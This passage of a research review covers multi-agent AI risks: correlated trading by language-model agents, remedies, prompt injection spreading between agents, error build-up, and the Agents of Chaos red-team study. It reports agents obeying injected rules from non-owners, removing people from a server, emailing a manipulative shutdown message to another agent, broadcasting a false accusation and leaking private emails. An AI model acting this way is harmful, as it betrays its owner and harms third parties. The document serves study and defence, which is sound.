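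The researchers ran 19 markets with people and three markets for each of six models, with 20 copies of the same model in each market. The table shows the typical distance of the price from 14, calculated as the square root of the reported mean squared error.

| Traders | Typical distance from 14 |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 |
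| Grok-2 | 4.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 |
| People (average price) | 20.7 |

The Grok-2 and Mistral markets had small bubbles followed by crashes. GPT-3.5 agents kept pushing the price up, and Gemini agents traded well below 14 before the price recovered. In three further markets, the researchers mixed four agents from each of the six models. The price stayed near 14 in two of these markets, but the third had a noticeable bubble, so mixing models did not reliably keep the price steady.

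The experiment probably favours language models. Its instructions contain everything needed to calculate the asset's value, and the exercise is well known, so it may be in the models' training data. Lopez-Lira's simulated exchange, where operators can give agents different strategies, did produce bubbles with some mixtures of agents. Henning and colleagues also found that AI agents' strategies varied less than people's. This similarity keeps prices steady when the common strategy is right, but leaves few traders to take the other side when it is wrong.

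### Shared opinions and synchronised selling

Kohli, an independent researcher, modelled a market in which AI agents manage the savings of many clients. The model separates agents' opinions about which shares to hold from their rules about when to sell. Its agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, but Kohli based the similarity of their opinions on measurements of real language models, including the estimate by Ross and colleagues.

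In the model, 40 per cent of the variance in an agent's opinions is specific to the client. Of the rest, 48 per cent is common to all AI providers and 52 per cent is specific to one provider. At present consumer market shares, two randomly chosen clients have a 66 per cent chance of using the same provider. The correlation between their agents' opinions is therefore:

0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) ≈ 0.49

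The agents' opinions vary like those of about two independent investors, however many clients there are. Spreading the clients evenly over a very large number of providers would raise that number to only 3.5.

Half of the agents sell some of a client's holdings when volatility exceeds a target, and 30 per cent sell half of the holdings when their value has fallen more than 15 per cent from its peak. The agents check these conditions every day and trade immediately when one is met.

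Kohli measured how far the agents' own trading pushed the market down over five-day periods. In the worst 1 per cent of periods, the fall was at least 0.6 per cent when agents managed 1 per cent of the market, 1.4 per cent when they managed 5 per cent, and 2.2 per cent when they managed 15 per cent. These thresholds were 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those for an older type of automated adviser that has the same opinions but reviews each client only once a month, on staggered dates.

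Concentrating clients with fewer providers did not make the falls worse. Agents with similar opinions mostly sell one share to buy another, which disturbs the prices of individual shares more than the market as a whole. The selling rules, by contrast, make many agents reduce all their shareholdings at the same time.

This result depends on opinions being mainly about individual shares. Kohli also tested five days of false bad news that made agents pessimistic about shares in general. When the news reached every provider, the agents' selling lowered the market by about 1.2 per cent, regardless of how clients were divided among providers. When it reached only one provider, the market fell by 1.05 per cent if that provider served 80 per cent of clients and by 0.19 per cent if it was one of ten equal providers.

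*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that using different models protects against a coordinated sell-off, while adding more trading agents on the same model does not. The argument includes deliberate attacks through the shared model, and Kohli's test of a single compromised provider supports that part. But Kohli found no benefit from using different models in ordinary sell-offs set off by risk rules.

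Kohli also replayed seven past downturns with agents managing 10 per cent of the market, and fast falls appear to be the main danger. The agents made the 2020 crash 8.6 percentage points deeper and the 1998 crash 2.5 points deeper. In the slower decline of 2008, they raised the low point by 1.5 points, because they had sold early and begun to buy back before the market reached its bottom.

### Remedies tested in the wealth-management model

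Kohli tested each remedy on the same simulated clients and share returns, with agents managing 5 per cent of the market.

| Remedy | Change in severe five-day falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers | No measurable change |
| Opinions tailored more closely to each client | Up 6% |
| Random variation added to agents' opinions | No measurable change to up 12% |
| Trades spread over five days | Down 24% |
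| Different risk-rule settings for different agents | Down 52% |
| Limit on agents' combined daily trading | Down 35% |
| The last three together | Down 63% |

The measures that changed agents' opinions did little or made matters worse. Adding random variation also led to so much extra trading that it reduced clients' risk-adjusted returns by up to 2.3 percentage points a year. The three measures that changed how agents traded were effective, and combining them had no measurable cost to clients.

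The best remedy depends on the selling rule. When every agent followed a volatility rule, varying the settings reduced the falls by 65 per cent and spreading out trades by 19 per cent. When every agent followed a loss rule, spreading out trades reduced the falls by 34 per cent, while varying the settings made no clear difference.

The limit on combined trading takes effect when agents' trades exceed 20 per cent of normal daily volume, and then caps them at 10 per cent. Used alone, it took effect on about 15 per cent of days, but on only 0.7 per cent when the other two measures were also in place. A stricter version cut severe falls by 59 per cent but restricted trading on more than half of all days.

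Such a limit requires knowing the total across competing firms. Kohli proposes that each firm add up its clients' trades and that a secure calculation combine the sums, with random noise to protect individuals. With 10 million clients, the limit worked as well as with exact figures. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered it on an extra 23 per cent of days.

Kohli also designed a warning index based on agents' total trading, market volatility and the effect of trades on prices. It explained 56 per cent of the variation in later severe falls across simulated economies not used to fit it, while concentration among AI providers explained none. The index has so far been tried only on data from the model it was designed for, so the example of VPIN, the supposed early warning of the flash crash, is a reason for caution.

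### What simulated markets can show

These simulations can show that a mechanism is possible and what strengthens it, but not how often it would cause trouble in a real market, because the answer depends on how the researchers model the other traders. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, the market maker never withdraws and always keeps the same gap between its buying and selling prices. In 2010, market makers did withdraw, and this was a large part of the problem in individual shares. A more realistic market maker might make the effect of false information worse.

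Kohli's model has no arbitrageurs or other traders who anticipate the agents' sales. Such traders might buy when the agents are forced to sell, or sell before them and deepen the fall. The model also runs in one-day steps, so it cannot reproduce a crash that takes minutes. Its estimates for past downturns are imprecise. With the three remedies combined, the estimated extra fall in 2020 was 2.5 percentage points, plus or minus 2.6.

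The age of the models matters too. Hansen and Lee found fairly independent and rational trading, as did Henning and colleagues, but both studies used models that developers have since replaced several times. Ross and colleagues used newer models and found that more capable models were more alike. The older results are therefore weak evidence that today's agents would trade independently.

### How much trading AI agents do today

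Wholesale markets, where banks and other large firms trade, showed little sign of autonomous AI agents in early 2026. *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body, drew on discussions with its members, who most often used AI for one part of a larger trading system, such as forecasting prices or estimating liquidity. Human traders supervised these systems, and separate controls limited the size of orders. The review found no fully autonomous trading, and as far as FMSB understood, firms were not using generative AI, which includes language models, in direct trading.

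In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech, Breeden (2026) likewise reported that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but warned that this could change quickly. The speech relies on the FMSB review, so it is not independent confirmation.

Higher adoption figures usually aren't specific to trading. A Cloud Security Alliance report found that 62 per cent of financial firms had deployed AI agents, according to CIO Dive, but that covers all uses. Official British data is out of date, as the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* relies on findings from 2024 while regulators carry out a new survey.

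Private investors may be further along. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey of 938 American investors in which 62 per cent said they used AI tools for investment decisions and 22 per cent said they used them to help with decisions about their portfolios. If thousands of people ask the same chatbot for advice, their trades could be correlated, even though someone who places the order themselves is not using an AI agent in the full sense.

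### Project Logos

Central banks have started to run their own experiments. *Project Logos* (2026) is a joint project of the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. It will put language-model agents in charge of portfolios in a simulated market and compare their decisions with those of rule-based managers under the same conditions. The project was still under way in June 2026.

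The researchers plan to study how the agents interpret information, divide money between investments and respond to constraints over time. According to a poster for BIS's *Project Logos*, they will also look for the causes of correlated behaviour, examine whether it amplifies market stress, and test interventions. Breeden suggested that they could also explore safeguards such as market-wide kill switches.

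Ross and colleagues used real language models but only one asset, while Kohli included many shares and detailed risk rules but no language models. A useful test would combine these features and give language-model agents and rule-based managers the same loss limit in the same falling market. If the language-model agents sold at different times while the rule-based managers sold together, Kohli's model would probably overstate the danger. If the language-model agents all sold at once even when they ran on different models, replacing the models would offer little protection.

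## Errors and instructions that pass from agent to agent

Contagion occurs when one agent passes an error, false belief or harmful instruction to another. It can make agents fail together even if they run on different models and follow different rules. Contagion requires contact between agents, unlike correlated behaviour, which only requires them to react alike.

Suppose a supplier's agent misreads a calendar and tells a shop's agent that a delivery will arrive on 3 June instead of 13 June. The shop's agent changes its stock plan and confirms orders with its customers' agents, which book fitters for 4 June. Every agent after the first acts correctly on the information it has.

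Contagion takes four steps:

1. An agent produces a message or file containing an error or a harmful instruction. The agent may have made the mistake itself, or an attacker may have supplied the text.
2. Another agent reads it in an email, a shared file or a public forum.
3. The reading agent's language model accepts the text as true, or as something to carry out.
4. That agent acts on the text, saves it in memory or sends it on, and the next reader repeats the process.

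Step 3 can happen because a language model receives its operator's rules, a user's request and the web page it is reading as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nothing in the sequence reliably separates instructions from information. Attackers can exploit this by hiding instructions in material that an agent will read, a technique called prompt injection. *Agents of Chaos* describes prompt injection as a structural feature of these systems, not a bug that developers can fix. However, models often refuse a harmful instruction because of what it asks for, so a hidden instruction may not spread beyond the first agent that reads it.

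According to *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), contagion requires both a usable path between agents and a recipient that adopts the behaviour. In its account, the path can arise by accident as well as through an attack.

Harm can spread even when no agent passes on the original content. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) distinguishes infection, in which each receiver repeats the harmful text, from cases in which properly working agents amplify what one compromised agent wrote. For example, if a compromised agent posts a false rumour of bankruptcy, other agents may sell, and the falling price may lead still more agents to sell. Teaching each agent to reject harmful instructions would not stop this, because their operators want them to sell on bad news.

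### When an error keeps spreading

Researchers borrow a measure from the study of epidemics. The reproduction number, R, measures how many further agents each infected agent infects on average, where "infected" means that the agent has taken up the content and may pass it on. In the simplest case:

R = contacts per agent × chance that each contact passes the content on

If R is above 1, each round of infections is on average larger than the last, while the spread dies out if R is below 1. The table shows an invented example in which every agent contacts five others that have not yet seen the content.

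| Chance of passing it on | R | New infections in round 5 | New infections in round 10 | Total after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 2 |
| 20% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 7.6 | 58 | 171 |

These are averages. Even at R = 1.5, the spread would die out by chance about 32 per cent of the time if the contacts responded independently, usually because the first few agents did not pass the content on.

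A forum that every agent reads puts each agent in contact with all the others, so R can exceed 1 even when agents are hard to infect. "Trading Agents or Market Crashers?" gives the example of StockAgent, an academic trading system with such a forum. Even for the most resistant model in that comparison, R exceeds 1 once more than ten agents take part, which implies that the model passes on harmful content in roughly one contact out of ten.

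Testing groups of agents separately can miss an outbreak that the groups could sustain together. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives a worked example with invented values. One infected agent in a well-connected group infects on average 0.75 others in its own group and 0.40 in a more isolated group. An infected agent in the isolated group infects on average 0.45 others in its own group and 0.55 in the well-connected one. Within each group alone, the spread would die out. When the groups interact, one infected agent in the well-connected group leads on average to 1.15 new infections in the next round and 1.26 in the round after that, and the combined R is 1.092. If the groups belonged to different operators, each could test its own agents, find an R below 1 and wrongly conclude that an outbreak was impossible.

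An average can also hide how uneven the spread is. In the simulation in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), 43 per cent of the agents infected by step 30 did not infect any others, while the most infectious fifth accounted for 62 per cent of the spread. The three largest spreaders directly infected 19, 16 and 12 agents. A test of a few agents could easily miss the largest spreaders. R eventually fell below 1 as the simulation ran out of uninfected agents.

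How quickly operators clean up infected agents matters too, because an agent can keep spreading the content until someone intervenes. *AgentWorm* (2026) takes account of this with the formula:

R = ln(1 + kp) / −ln(1 − γ)

Here k is the number of contacts per round, p the chance of passing the content on, and γ the share of infected agents that operators clean up each round. With five contacts and 5 per cent cleaned up, R was between 21 and 32, depending on the value of p measured in experiments. If operators clean up half of the infected agents each round, the same formula gives an R of about 1.6 to 2.4. Cleaned agents can catch the infection again, so it would then settle at 36 to 58 per cent of all agents.

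These figures are projections for a network in which every agent has the same number of contacts. "Collective Loss of Control" warns that limited capacity, repeated contacts and shared causes of failure can all shift the threshold, so operators would have to estimate R for each deployment.

### Errors that build up through rewriting

Information can deteriorate as it passes from agent to agent, even without an attacker. Hammond and colleagues tested this with 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each article, and GPT-3.5 then rewrote the articles repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with a humorous tone. After each rewrite, GPT-3.5 answered the questions from the new text, and GPT-4 marked the answers. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 per cent at the start to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite.

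On average, each rewrite lost about 6 per cent of the remaining correct answers, which an editor comparing it with the previous version might not notice. Part of the loss may be harmless, since a short, funny version of an article will omit some facts. The experiment also used models that are now old.

A newer experiment used stricter instructions. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave 19 models reversible editing tasks, such as splitting an accounting ledger into separate files and merging them again. The documents came from 52 fields of work. A perfect model would restore the original document, so any remaining difference is an error. The table shows how closely the models' final documents matched the originals, where 100 is a perfect match.

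| Model | After 2 edits | After 8 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 88.9 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 82.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 82.0 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 19.9 | 14.7 |

Newer models did much better than GPT-4o but still lost about a quarter of the content on average. Giving four of the models tools to edit files and run code made their results slightly worse. Short tests also predicted results on long chains poorly. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits, but 48 and 64 respectively after twenty.

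The experiment had each model edit its own earlier output, so it did not test a chain of different agents. But each edit began in a new session with no memory of the previous one, which is much like handing the document to another copy of the same model. Results also varied by document type. Most models edited Python code almost without loss, so errors may build up more slowly where the format is strict.

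### Simulated outbreaks in 2024

*Agent Smith* (2024) showed in simulations that harmful instructions could spread from agent to agent. The agents could process text and images, and they chatted with one another and shared pictures. A manipulated image given to 1,024 of about a million agents affected almost all of them before the 32nd round of chat. Going from 1 in 1,024 agents to all of them takes only ten doublings, so a large population offers little protection when R, the average number of agents that each infected agent infects, is well above 1. Simpler injected instructions infected none of the 256 agents in a smaller test.

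*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tracked how a plain-text instruction spread through simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs. Starting from one agent, the instruction reached everyone in fewer than five turns in the smallest town and in about eleven in the largest. This happened only when agents kept recalling the instruction from memory. When they did not, the number of infected agents soon fell to zero.

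In a separate test, Lee and Tiwari found that GPT-4o ignored harmful instructions more often than the older GPT-3.5, but copied them and carried them out more accurately when it did follow them. A more capable model may therefore be harder to infect but more dangerous once infected. "Share-Borne AI Virus" reports that its longest chain of infections occurred with one of the less susceptible models, because there were enough agents and time.

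All of these outbreaks began with text or images that researchers had designed to spread. The outbreaks show that language-model agents can keep such material spreading, but not how often a harmful instruction would start to spread outside a laboratory.

### The agents in *Agents of Chaos*

In *Agents of Chaos*, Natalie Shapira and colleagues studied six agents that had real tools and held real conversations. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging services, long-term memory and other programs. Four agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The other two (Doug and Mira) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each group had its own server on Discord, a chat service.

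Each agent had its own virtual machine and could run commands, install software, send email and edit any file in its workspace, including its own instructions. The researchers did not restrict the agents' use of tools. Every 30 minutes, the software was supposed to prompt each agent to check whether anything needed its attention.

For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents fail, a method known as red-teaming. Shapira (2026) counts ten vulnerabilities and six examples of safe behaviour. Many of the failures involved one agent and one person, such as when an agent disclosed private emails to someone other than its owner. Fewer cases involved agents affecting each other.

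### What the agents passed on

The longest exchange began when a researcher who owned neither agent told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a further question. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. Each message led to one reply, so the exchange did not grow, but it had no natural end. Without being asked, the agents also designed a procedure for coordinating with each other, and Flux set up a background task to check for Ash's messages indefinitely.

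The loop used a modest number of tokens, fewer than 7,000 a day, and the researcher had set it up deliberately. In an earlier incident, an owner shut down Flux because it seemed to be stuck in a loop with another agent. It later turned out that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages.

Flux also made a mistake without receiving false information from another agent. It read its own posts in a shared channel, treated them as coming from a second copy of itself, and published its source code to compare the two. Ash correctly identified the mistake but did not intervene. Flux recovered after about six minutes.

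An agent named Doug taught another agent, Mira, how to download research papers. Doug's first instructions failed because Mira's machine had no web browser and the website blocked the download. The two agents then compared their systems and found a method that worked. *Agents of Chaos* argues that agents could spread unsafe practices in the same way. This practice was useful, so the evidence for that claim comes mainly from another case.

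In that case, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a set of rules for the Discord server and to save a link to them in its memory. The researcher could still edit the rules and later added harmful ones. Ash followed them, removing people from the server and sending Flux a manipulative email meant to make it shut down. Ash also shared the link with Jarvis without being told to. The paper does not report that Flux shut down or that Jarvis did anything harmful, so it documents an agent passing on an instruction but not another agent obeying it.

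After the two weeks ended, a researcher posing as Ash's owner sent it a false accusation against an invented person and told it to warn everyone it could. Ash emailed its contacts, and several people wrote to the researcher within minutes. It also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but its account was temporarily suspended for an unrelated reason. One instruction reached a whole mailing list, so the number of contacts an agent has matters as much as the chance of convincing each one.

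### Where the agents resisted

In one test, a researcher tried to get an agent to publish a disguised message telling other agents to send out information and spread a false alarm. The agent deciphered the message and refused to post it. It also refused when the researcher put the instructions in an image or claimed that the agent's safety rules had been switched off.

A researcher asked Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira complied. When they later compared notes on Discord, Doug said the request looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and Mira agreed to be more careful. Caution can therefore spread through the same channels as errors. This case gave the researchers the idea for the false-accusation test, in which the warning itself was the harmful content.

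Doug and Mira also rejected an email from someone who claimed to be their real owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. They were right, but they checked the claim by asking the Discord account that had supposedly been stolen, and an impostor would have given the same answer. Each agent then treated the other's agreement as further support, although both relied on the same faulty check.

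### What a small red-team study can establish

*Agents of Chaos* shows that these failures are possible, with several examples in a setting closer to ordinary use than the simulations of 2024, but it cannot show how common they are. The researchers say they did not aim to estimate failure rates, and they did not record every unsuccessful attempt, so R cannot be calculated from their cases.

The agents were also less independent than the nine-day conversation might suggest. People started most of their actions, scheduled tasks often failed to run, and the agents rarely pursued long projects on their own even when told to. More reliable software could make useful work easier, but it could also give errors more chances to spread.

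The clearest failures between agents involved agents that used Kimi K2.5, and two of the examples of resistance involved Claude Opus 4.6. This is weak evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 is safer in groups, because different researchers tried different things with each agent, and Mira, which also used Claude Opus 4.6, complied with many requests from people who did not own it.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site that opened in January 2026, is a possible place to observe contagion among agents with many different owners. Its posts and comments are supposed to come from AI agents. According to *Let There Be Claws* (2026), the site reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February, but far fewer agents were active. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) counted 6,159 active agents in the first three and a half days, and *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh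 Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) collected just over 120,000 profiles in 40 days.

It is unclear how much of the content came from agents acting on their own. According to "Let There Be Claws", the site had weak or no checks on whether an agent or a person ran an account. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) cites a report that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site. *When Agents Talk* (2026) summarises a study by Li, which concludes that people directed the site's best-known trends, including talk of consciousness, new religions and hostility to humans. Those trends are therefore poor evidence that agents spread such ideas among themselves.

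The agents also interacted less than the number of posts suggests. Holtz found that 93.5 per cent of comments received no reply and that 34.1 per cent of messages were exact copies of widely used templates. The copies could result from contagion, but they could also come from agents with the same instructions or one person running many accounts. Over the longer period, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 3.3 per cent of interactions were mutual, compared with 22 to 60 per cent on human platforms. Holtz measured about 20 per cent in the first days, so the figure may depend on the period and the method.

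An agent can act on a post without answering it, so errors and instructions may spread widely even when posts get few replies. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a study by Manik in which 18.4 per cent of posts contained language that encouraged readers to act. It also cites a finding that the top tenth of posts received 96.64 per cent of all upvotes. If upvotes reflect how many agents read a post, a harmful instruction in a popular post could reach a large share of the site's agents at once.

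It is less certain that the readers would obey. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents ignored general advice, such as advice to upvote good posts, until it became an explicit step in their checklist. An error in a shared checklist might therefore spread much further than the same error in a conversation.

One incident from *Agents of Chaos* did spread from one owner's agent to another's. After a researcher asked Ash to delete a message containing a made-up password, Ash wiped its own email set-up and then described the episode on Moltbook. The next day, acquaintances told the researchers that an unrelated agent had posted a list of "arrests" that included Ash, for stealing credentials. The post misreported Ash's public account of a mistake as a crime, since the researcher had given Ash the password and asked it to delete the message.

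## Why no single developer or operator can prevent these failures

The developer of a language model can train it to resist harmful instructions, and the operator of an agent can limit what it can do. Both steps help, but neither controls how agents with different owners affect one another. Any one firm faces five obstacles to preventing these failures. Its precautions can make matters worse for other firms, nobody sees the whole system, and tests cannot cover every combination of agents. Firms that take precautions also receive little of the benefit, and it is often unclear who is liable for the harm.

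OpenAI operated all the agents that carried out the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and had the authority to stop them. When agents belong to different operators, no one has the authority to stop them all.

### Aligning each agent with its owner

In AI safety research, alignment usually means making an AI system act according to the values and preferences of the person or organisation it works for. Hammond and colleagues argue that this is not enough once agents interact, because even capable, aligned agents with very similar goals "may end up producing arbitrarily disastrous outcomes". They base this on theoretical work, not an observed disaster.

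The traveller's dilemma, a puzzle from game theory, shows how such a failure could happen. Two agents each name a whole-dollar amount from $2 to $100 without knowing the other's choice. If the amounts match, each owner receives that amount. If they differ, the owner whose agent named the lower amount receives that amount plus $2, and the other owner receives the lower amount minus $2.

The two owners' payments never differ by more than $4, so both benefit almost equally from high numbers. But if one agent names 100, the other does better by naming 99, which pays $101. An agent that expects 99 does better with 98, and the same reasoning leads down to 2. Agents that follow it to the end earn their owners $2 each instead of $100. If the highest number were a million, the owners would lose far more, although their interests would be just as close.

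The result depends on the assumptions that each agent cares only about its own owner's money, cannot make binding promises, and expects the other to reason the same way. If an agent valued the other owner's dollar at more than a third of its own owner's, it would have no reason to undercut 100, because naming 99 gains its owner $1 and costs the other owner $3.

The claim also depends on the definition of alignment. Some writers use the word more broadly, to mean that a system's actions are good and not merely what its owner wants. An agent aligned in that sense would give weight to the harm it does to others, though it could still cause harm it did not foresee.

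Hammond and colleagues do not think conflict between aligned agents is inevitable. Situations in which one side can gain only what the other loses seem fairly rare, so agents that are good at cooperating could often find an outcome that suits both owners. Such agents can help less when their owners are bitterly opposed.

*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that even perfect alignment of every model cannot prevent failure when feedback and shared incentives dominate the agents' behaviour. The paper is conceptual and leaves experiments for later. It also defines emergent systemic risk as something that tests of single models cannot reveal, so such tests miss it by definition. How much real harm fits that definition is still an open question.

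Each of the two booksellers' programs followed its seller's rule exactly, so better alignment would not have prevented their failure. But it might have prevented many of the failures in *Agents of Chaos*, such as when Ash followed harmful rules from someone who was not its owner. Aligning each agent would therefore remove some failures between agents but not others.

### When caution makes a shortage worse

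During the 2010 flash crash, market makers' systems paused their trading in shares "as they were designed to do", according to The Economist's *What caused the flash crash?* (2010), and other sellers lost the bids they depended on.

An invented example shows how one pause can lead to the next. Sellers offer 600 contracts a minute, and ten market makers share them equally. Each firm's system pauses if its share exceeds the firm's per-minute buying limit. The five most cautious firms have limits of 55, 65, 70, 80 and 95 contracts, and the other five each have a limit of 100.

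| Firms still buying | Contracts per firm | Lowest remaining limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 55 | One firm pauses |
| 9 | 67 | 65 | One firm pauses |
| 8 | 75 | 70 | One firm pauses |
| 7 | 86 | 80 | One firm pauses |
| 6 | 100 | 95 | One firm pauses |
| 5 | 120 | 100 | All five pause |

If the most cautious firm had set its limit at 61 instead of 55, nobody would have paused. But to know this, the firm would have needed to know the other nine limits and how much sellers were about to offer. A limit of 55 may have been right for a firm with little capital, and a higher one could have ruined it on another day.

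If Waddell & Reed's selling algorithm had paused during the fall, it would have eased the pressure on everyone else. But caution backfires when it withdraws something that others need at that moment, such as bids in a falling market. The same could happen with AI agents outside trading. If several banks' agents all froze transfers at the first sign of fraud, each bank would protect itself, but shops and employers might be unable to pay anyone.

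### Records held by hundreds of firms

About 250 firms handled E-mini trades for thousands of accounts between 2 and 3 p.m. on the day of the crash. Each firm had records of its own customers' orders, but none could see why the others were selling.

Regulators could collect records from all the firms and exchanges, but the work was slow. CFTC and SEC staff had to combine data on thousands of products and millions of trades. The records had no standard format, collection was not fully automated, and staff had to check the data before using it. For shares alone, according to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010), the SEC analysed more than 19 billion traded shares. It also examined the best bid and offer on each exchange, for every millisecond of the day, in more than 7,800 securities.

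After twelve days the staff had six working hypotheses. They had found no evidence of a typing error, computer hacking or terrorism, but could not completely rule them out. Their full account appeared 147 days after the crash. Trading records show what a firm did but not why, so the staff also interviewed market participants, as SEC chair Mary Schapiro noted in ThinkAdvisor's *Schapiro, Kanjorski Comment on Flash Crash Report* (2010).

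Even after the regulators published their findings, the firms could not see everything the regulators had seen. American law generally forbids the CFTC to disclose information about individual traders, so the staff did not name the seller of the 75,000 contracts. The rule protects firms from rivals who would copy or exploit their strategies, but it also makes it hard for a firm to learn how its own program affected another's.

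A simple safeguard can still work with partial information. The Chicago exchange's software paused E-mini trading without data on who was selling or what had happened in New York. An outsider can also sometimes work out the cause. Michael Eisen did so from the two booksellers' public prices, though he had only two programs to understand.

Records of AI agents' activity may be harder to interpret than records of trading orders, because agents often communicate in ordinary language. Bisconti and colleagues argue that investigators could have every message and still misread the exchange, since agents may gradually start using the same words differently. The owner who shut down Flux in *Agents of Chaos* made a simpler mistake, believing that two agents were in a loop when a person was prompting the conversation.

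Better record-keeping would help. According to Bisconti and colleagues, Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute, labels messages with their origin so that researchers can later trace how one led to another. This is fairly easy in a test that one organisation controls, but competing operators would first have to agree on a format and then let someone else read their agents' messages.

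### Too many combinations to test

A developer can test its own agent thoroughly before release, but the agent will then meet others that were not in the test. With n kinds of agent, there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs and 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible groups of two or more kinds. There are 2ⁿ ways to include or leave out each kind, from which we subtract the empty group and the n groups with only one kind.

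| Kinds of agent | Pairs | Groups of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 26 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,013 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,555 |
| 50 | 1,225 | about 1.1 million billion |

At one minute per group, testing every combination of 20 kinds would take about two years, and 50 kinds would take about two billion years. The table also leaves out the number of copies of each agent and the instructions operators give them. Fish and colleagues' pricing experiments showed that those instructions matter.

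The agents also change after the test. If the developers of 20 kinds of agent each release one update a month, some agent changes every day and a half on average. Each update affects 19 of the 190 pairs and about half of all possible groups. A developer's test results would therefore be out of date within days, even if it never updated its own agent.

Testing is less difficult than these numbers imply if most failures need only two or three kinds of agent. There are 1,140 groups of three among 20 kinds, and a large developer could test all of them. It could also sample larger groups at random or concentrate on the most widely used agents. These tests would probably catch many failures that depend on which agents meet.

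Testing by a single developer or operator would be less useful for catching failures that depend on how many agents interact. A harmful instruction may die out in each operator's own tests but keep spreading once the operators' agents are connected. A selling rule that is harmless in a test with 100 clients may cause harm when it governs 5 per cent of the market.

According to Hammond and colleagues, developers usually test their systems in isolation, and when they simulate attacks, they simulate a malicious person rather than another AI agent. A test of one model can therefore miss a danger that comes from combining several. For example, an attacker could split a cyberattack into harmless-looking steps and give each step to a different model, so that no model does anything its developer would have flagged.

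Hammond and colleagues suggest that developers may need to test their agents together, since the agents could interact after release. Without joint tests, each developer has to guess how its competitors' agents will behave. But such tests could reveal commercial secrets, and researchers still know little about which failures to test for. Governments could help organise the tests through AI safety institutes.

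### Who pays for caution

Even a firm that could see the danger might have little reason to reduce it, because the other firms would bear most of the harm its agent causes. Economists call such a cost to others an externality. Suppose fifty firms run trading agents in the same market and share any loss from a crash equally. Each time a firm slows down its agent, it loses $1 million in missed trades but cuts the expected total loss by $10 million. Its own share of that saving is one fiftieth, or $0.2 million, so it ends up $0.8 million worse off, even though the fifty firms together gain $9 million.

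The next table shows one firm's result, in millions of dollars, compared with a market in which nobody slows down.

| Other firms that slow down | If the firm does not | If the firm does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 25 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| 49 | 9.8 | 9.0 |

Each firm is better off by $0.8 million if it keeps its agent fast, whatever the others do. If all fifty firms reason this way, none slows its agent down and each misses a gain of $9 million. They could agree to slow down, but any firm that secretly broke the agreement would gain $0.8 million and cost the others a total of $9.8 million. The firms would need a way to check on one another, which is difficult when each keeps its own records.

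Each firm has even less incentive to slow down if part of the loss falls on people outside the fifty firms, such as small investors. If these outsiders bear half of the loss, each firm saves only $0.1 million by slowing down.

The example assumes that each firm that slows down reduces the loss by the same amount. The answer changes if slowing down has no effect until 40 firms do it, at which point the expected loss falls by $400 million. If 39 firms have already slowed down, the next one saves $8 million at a cost of $1 million, so it will slow down too. None of the 40 then has a reason to speed up again. The firms need only confidence that enough others will slow down, so penalties are unnecessary. But if each firm expects the others to do nothing, none will slow down.

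Hammond and colleagues conclude that private companies will probably do too little about multi-agent risks on their own, because many of these risks have this structure. They expect companies to build some of the shared tools agents need, such as a common language, which developers can earn money from because it makes their agents more useful. Tools for monitoring agents and reporting incidents are more likely to go unbuilt because they benefit everyone, including competitors.

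Poor incentives explain only part of what happened in 2010. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that Waddell & Reed was one of the larger losers, so it had good reason to sell more slowly, at least in hindsight. A firm that does not know how the market will react can harm itself as well as others, and making it pay for the damage would not give it that knowledge.

### Harm without a clear breach

Lawsuits can correct poor incentives by making those who cause harm pay for it. Hammond and colleagues describe two difficulties in applying this to AI agents, the first of which is deciding who is liable for a single agent. Courts often hold people liable only if they had a duty to take reasonable care and failed to do so. If neither the developer nor the user intended the harm or should have expected it, neither may be liable. Courts have so far made few decisions about what people should expect of an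 AI agent.

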